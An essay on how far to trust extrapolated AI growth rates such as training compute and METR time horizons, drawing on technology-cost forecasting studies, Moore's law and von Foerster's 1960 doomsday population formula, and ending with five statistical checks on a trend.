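The estimated growth rates for AI share several weaknesses with the rate-of-living constant, but that alone does not show that they will fail as forecasts. The argument from biology to AI runs as follows:

1. Appealing constants have failed when researchers looked at more cases. Lifetime energy use per gram varied less than twofold among Rubner's five mammals and 28-fold among Austad and Fischer's 164.
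2. The AI growth rates come from similar samples, in which many models are related and a few exclusions can change the slope.
3. Forecasters should therefore trust those rates less than the straight lines on the plots suggest.

The claim about AI samples is well supported. For example, two Go programs changed the estimated growth of training compute, and a new set of tasks shortened METR's estimated doubling time. The conclusion is weaker, because biologists and forecasters use constants for different purposes.

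### One industry followed through time

Biologists who test the rate-of-living hypothesis compare many species at one time, and a newly studied species, such as a bat, may be very different from the others. Forecasters follow one industry over many years. Next year's leading AI models will come from much the same companies, data centres and methods as this year's, so a forecaster can expect most of the causes of a trend to stay in place over a year or two.

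A biologist who doubts a pattern in mammals can check it in birds, which evolved separately. AI forecasters have only one industry to study, so they can't find out whether training compute would still have grown fivefold a year with different investors. They can widen their sample only by waiting or by looking at other technologies.

The difference between comparing species and comparing years also matters less for some AI estimates than for others. Researchers add up training compute more or less directly, but they usually estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing models that differ in size, data and developer. This resembles comparing species, and confounders can distort it in the same way.

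A trend can be useful for forecasting without being a law, as long as its underlying causes keep working together as they did before. Body mass helps to predict the lifespan of an unstudied mammal, whatever the reason, and a company planning a data centre can use the growth rate of training compute without knowing what drives it. But a trend is not enough to predict what would happen if one of its causes changed, for example if a government restricted the supply of chips. The effect would depend on how much of AI progress comes from compute, which forecasters can't work out from the trend in capability alone.

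The rate-of-living constant also predicted poorly, misjudging some lifespans by a factor of about three. So the useful question about an AI growth rate is how large its forecast errors are likely to be, and we cannot answer that from failed constants in other sciences.

### How well extrapolation has worked

Those failed constants are themselves a selected sample. The Titius-Bode rule is famous partly because Neptune's orbit didn't fit it, and few people write cautionary histories of trends that held. Estimating how often trends fail requires a set of trends that weren't chosen because they failed.

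Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, came close to this. They gathered every cost record they could find that met a few conditions, such as at least ten years of cost and production data without a gap. The records covered 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They then used hindcasting, which means they fitted a rule to the data available at a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

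The researchers tested six rules for forecasting technology costs. Under a generalized version of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Among the remaining rules, forecast accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the rule used.

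Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, in which each year brings the usual change plus a random shock, and later years start from wherever the shock left the cost. The variance of the forecast error is then:

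K² (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate.

For a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 9.2K² with six past changes and 5.8K² with thirty. Even unlimited data would leave 5K², so extending the record beyond six changes can remove less than half of the variance. A short record also gives a poor estimate of K. Accounting for this multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes, and raises the two figures to 15.3 and 6.3 times the estimated K².

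Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the latest five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Forecasts improved when they used longer records, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

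The table applies the basic formula to three of their technologies, for a forecast five years ahead from six past changes.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | K | Typical error in cost | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.6-fold | 4.5 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.1-fold | 1.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 12-fold | 3.0 |

A forecast of DNA sequencing costs that was off by a factor of 12 would be useless for budgeting, but costs fell so fast that the error amounts to only three years of progress. A forecast can therefore be far off about the level in a given year and still be useful for predicting when a technology will reach a given level.

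These encouraging results probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would keep improving. If a technology improved for a decade and then stalled, Farmer and Lafond might have dropped it, and with it all the bad forecasts it would have produced. They also repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample, but this check could not detect the problem because they drew the halves from the 53 remaining technologies.

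Training compute also differs from the unit costs that Farmer and Lafond forecast. Most of its growth comes from higher spending, so it is more like a production figure. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth.

AI quantities also grow faster. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while training compute grew fivefold. In their data, technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. If that relationship holds at fivefold growth, their two fitted lines give K values of 0.7 and 1.2, which imply typical five-year errors of about 9-fold and 43-fold. Neither line is reliable so far outside the data, but the small errors for solar panels are a poor guide to the errors AI forecasters should expect.

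Agreement between several trends offers some reassurance, but less than it seems to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that confidence should increase when independent trends in compute, benchmark scores and time horizons converge. But all three depend on spending by the same few developers, so they are not fully independent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so two methods can agree and both be wrong.

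### A trend that lasted and one that broke

Moore's law is the best precedent for trusting an exponential trend in computing. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The forecast ranges covered every count from 2014 to 2018. The rate was not constant, since Moore halved the expected pace in 1975. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a single rate is a reasonable approximation only over shorter ones.

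Chip companies used Moore's law to plan, which probably helped the trend last. A company that fell behind had a reason to speed up because it knew what its rivals were aiming for. Shocks would then tend to cancel out, and forecast errors would grow more slowly than in a random walk. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite tendency across their sample, so a forecaster should not assume that a trend corrects itself unless someone is working to maintain it.

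World population once seemed to follow an even longer trend. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that population multiplied by the years left is almost constant. So the population doubles each time the remaining time halves, and becomes infinite when no time is left. Kurzweil's chart of milestones has the same mathematical form. The fitted date was late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The paper's title named Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls that choice a joke in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

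The evidence was better than this suggests. The formula matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average, and the researchers had removed estimates that seemed to be copied from one another. They also proposed a cause: people can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might improve living conditions and grow faster.

The formula did well for three decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the failure to about 1993, when the population began to fall behind the formula. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, dates it slightly later, with the population still ahead in 1994. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the actual population was about 6 billion, and 205 billion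 for the start of 2026, when it was a little over 8 billion.

The cause of the growth had changed much earlier. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. Under the formula, that rate would have kept rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.9% in 1993. But the population had started above the formula's prediction, and slower growth took decades to close the gap. Stuart Umpleby's website, which collects replies to the paper, lists a 1987 piece in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, published when the growth rate had been below its peak for about two decades.

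Cohen attributes the break to people choosing to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that cutting the birth rate by about half would stop population growth at the time, and called for a "peoplo-stat" to control fertility. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene.

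The margin of 5.5 years covered errors in fitting the formula, but not the chance that people would change their behaviour. The researchers also applied the formula to the past and calculated that the first human lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They presented this as a bit of fun, but it showed that the formula could not hold far outside the data.

### When doubt makes a forecast worse

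Some of the worst recent AI forecasts came from people who doubted a trend. In her 2020 forecast, Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main source had measured, and later evidence suggests that using the measured rate would have made her forecast more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

A more recent example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). It fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at that point. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months later, so the curve implied a ceiling of at most about five hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the paper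 appeared.

Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps explain the miss. They minimized squared errors in minutes, so a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counted 900 times as much as one on a four-minute horizon, and the last few models largely determined the curve. A second version, with separate curves for basic ability and reasoning, put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026, but the METR update in November still found exponential growth. Ge and colleagues said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show, correctly, that the data could not rule out a plateau.

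Forecasters have made the same kind of mistake outside AI. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and statistical models tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

This doesn't mean forecasters should always expect faster progress. Anyone who extended OpenAI's 2018 trend would have vastly overestimated GPT-4's training compute. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In their own tests, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than predicted. Because AI has recently moved fast, people in 2026 remember the cautious AI forecasts that failed, so those failures are a selected sample too.

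Astral Codex Ten rightly concludes from Cotra's case that uncertainty applies in both directions. A weak trend is a reason to widen the range of possible dates to include both earlier and later ones. Moving the middle of the range requires a specific reason, such as a limit on chip supply or evidence that AI is speeding up research. Cotra now has less to extrapolate from in either direction. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she wrote that she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out full automation of AI research during 2026, though she put the chance at only about 10%.

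### Five checks on a growth rate

Forecasters can find many of the problems with a growth rate before they rely on it. One check is to refit the trend, leaving out a different developer or model family each time. If the slope changes a lot without OpenAI's models, the trend partly reflects the history of that one company. Biologists run a similar check when they refit a trend across species without bats.

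Different versions of a benchmark need similar treatment. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven AI systems that METR had measured with both its old and new tasks. On logarithmic axes, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. That difference alone would shorten METR's old doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 137, close to the 131 METR found with the new tasks. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the change of scale, and someone who joined old measurements to new ones would mistake that change for faster progress.

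Another check is to vary the rule for excluding cases. A forecaster can list the reasonable rules before looking at the plot, fit the trend under each one, and report all the results. This catches exclusions chosen because they improved the fit. If every rule gives nearly the same date, there is also no need to settle whether AlphaGo Zero belongs in the data.

Simulating a null model shows whether a straight line is as impressive as it looks. Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial datasets with the same number of technologies and record lengths as the real one, then ran their whole forecasting procedure on each. They needed to because forecasts from overlapping years are not independent.

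The same idea applies to METR's original trend, which had an R-squared of 0.98. Suppose the time horizon's yearly growth varies at random around an average of 3.6-fold, with K equal to 0.5. In a typical year, it might grow between 2.2-fold and 5.9-fold. A straight line through six years of such data would still have an R-squared of about 0.98. A forecast five years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 4.5, or about 14 months of progress. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the high R-squared makes yearly growth look much steadier than it is.

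Breaking the rate into its causes can reveal a coming change while the total still seems to be on trend. Someone who watched birth rates instead of population could have seen that the 1960 formula was failing more than two decades before its forecasts went wrong. Forecasters of training compute can similarly track the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs separately, since each has its own limit. Fitting an elaborate model to a short record is risky, however, as Nagy and colleagues found when they had to drop the combined rule. Tracking the causes is most useful for spotting limits and changes, even when a simple trend gives the better short-term forecast.

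Finally, a forecaster can use a distribution of growth rates instead of a single rate. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, does a simple version of this. Its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, if the mass launched keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. It then repeats the calculation with the average rates over the last 10 and 30 years. Comparing the results can show when a forecast depends on the period chosen, which matters here because progress seems to have sped up after 2010.

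Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticized Cotra's forecast for using single values where it needed distributions, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Distributions based on data available in 2020 would have changed the forecast. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap in her forecast takes about 18 years to close at her own rate of algorithmic progress, 15 at the rate for image models, and 10 at the rate for translation in the same paper. A forecaster who thought the three rates equally likely would have given a one-in-three chance to a date around 2030.
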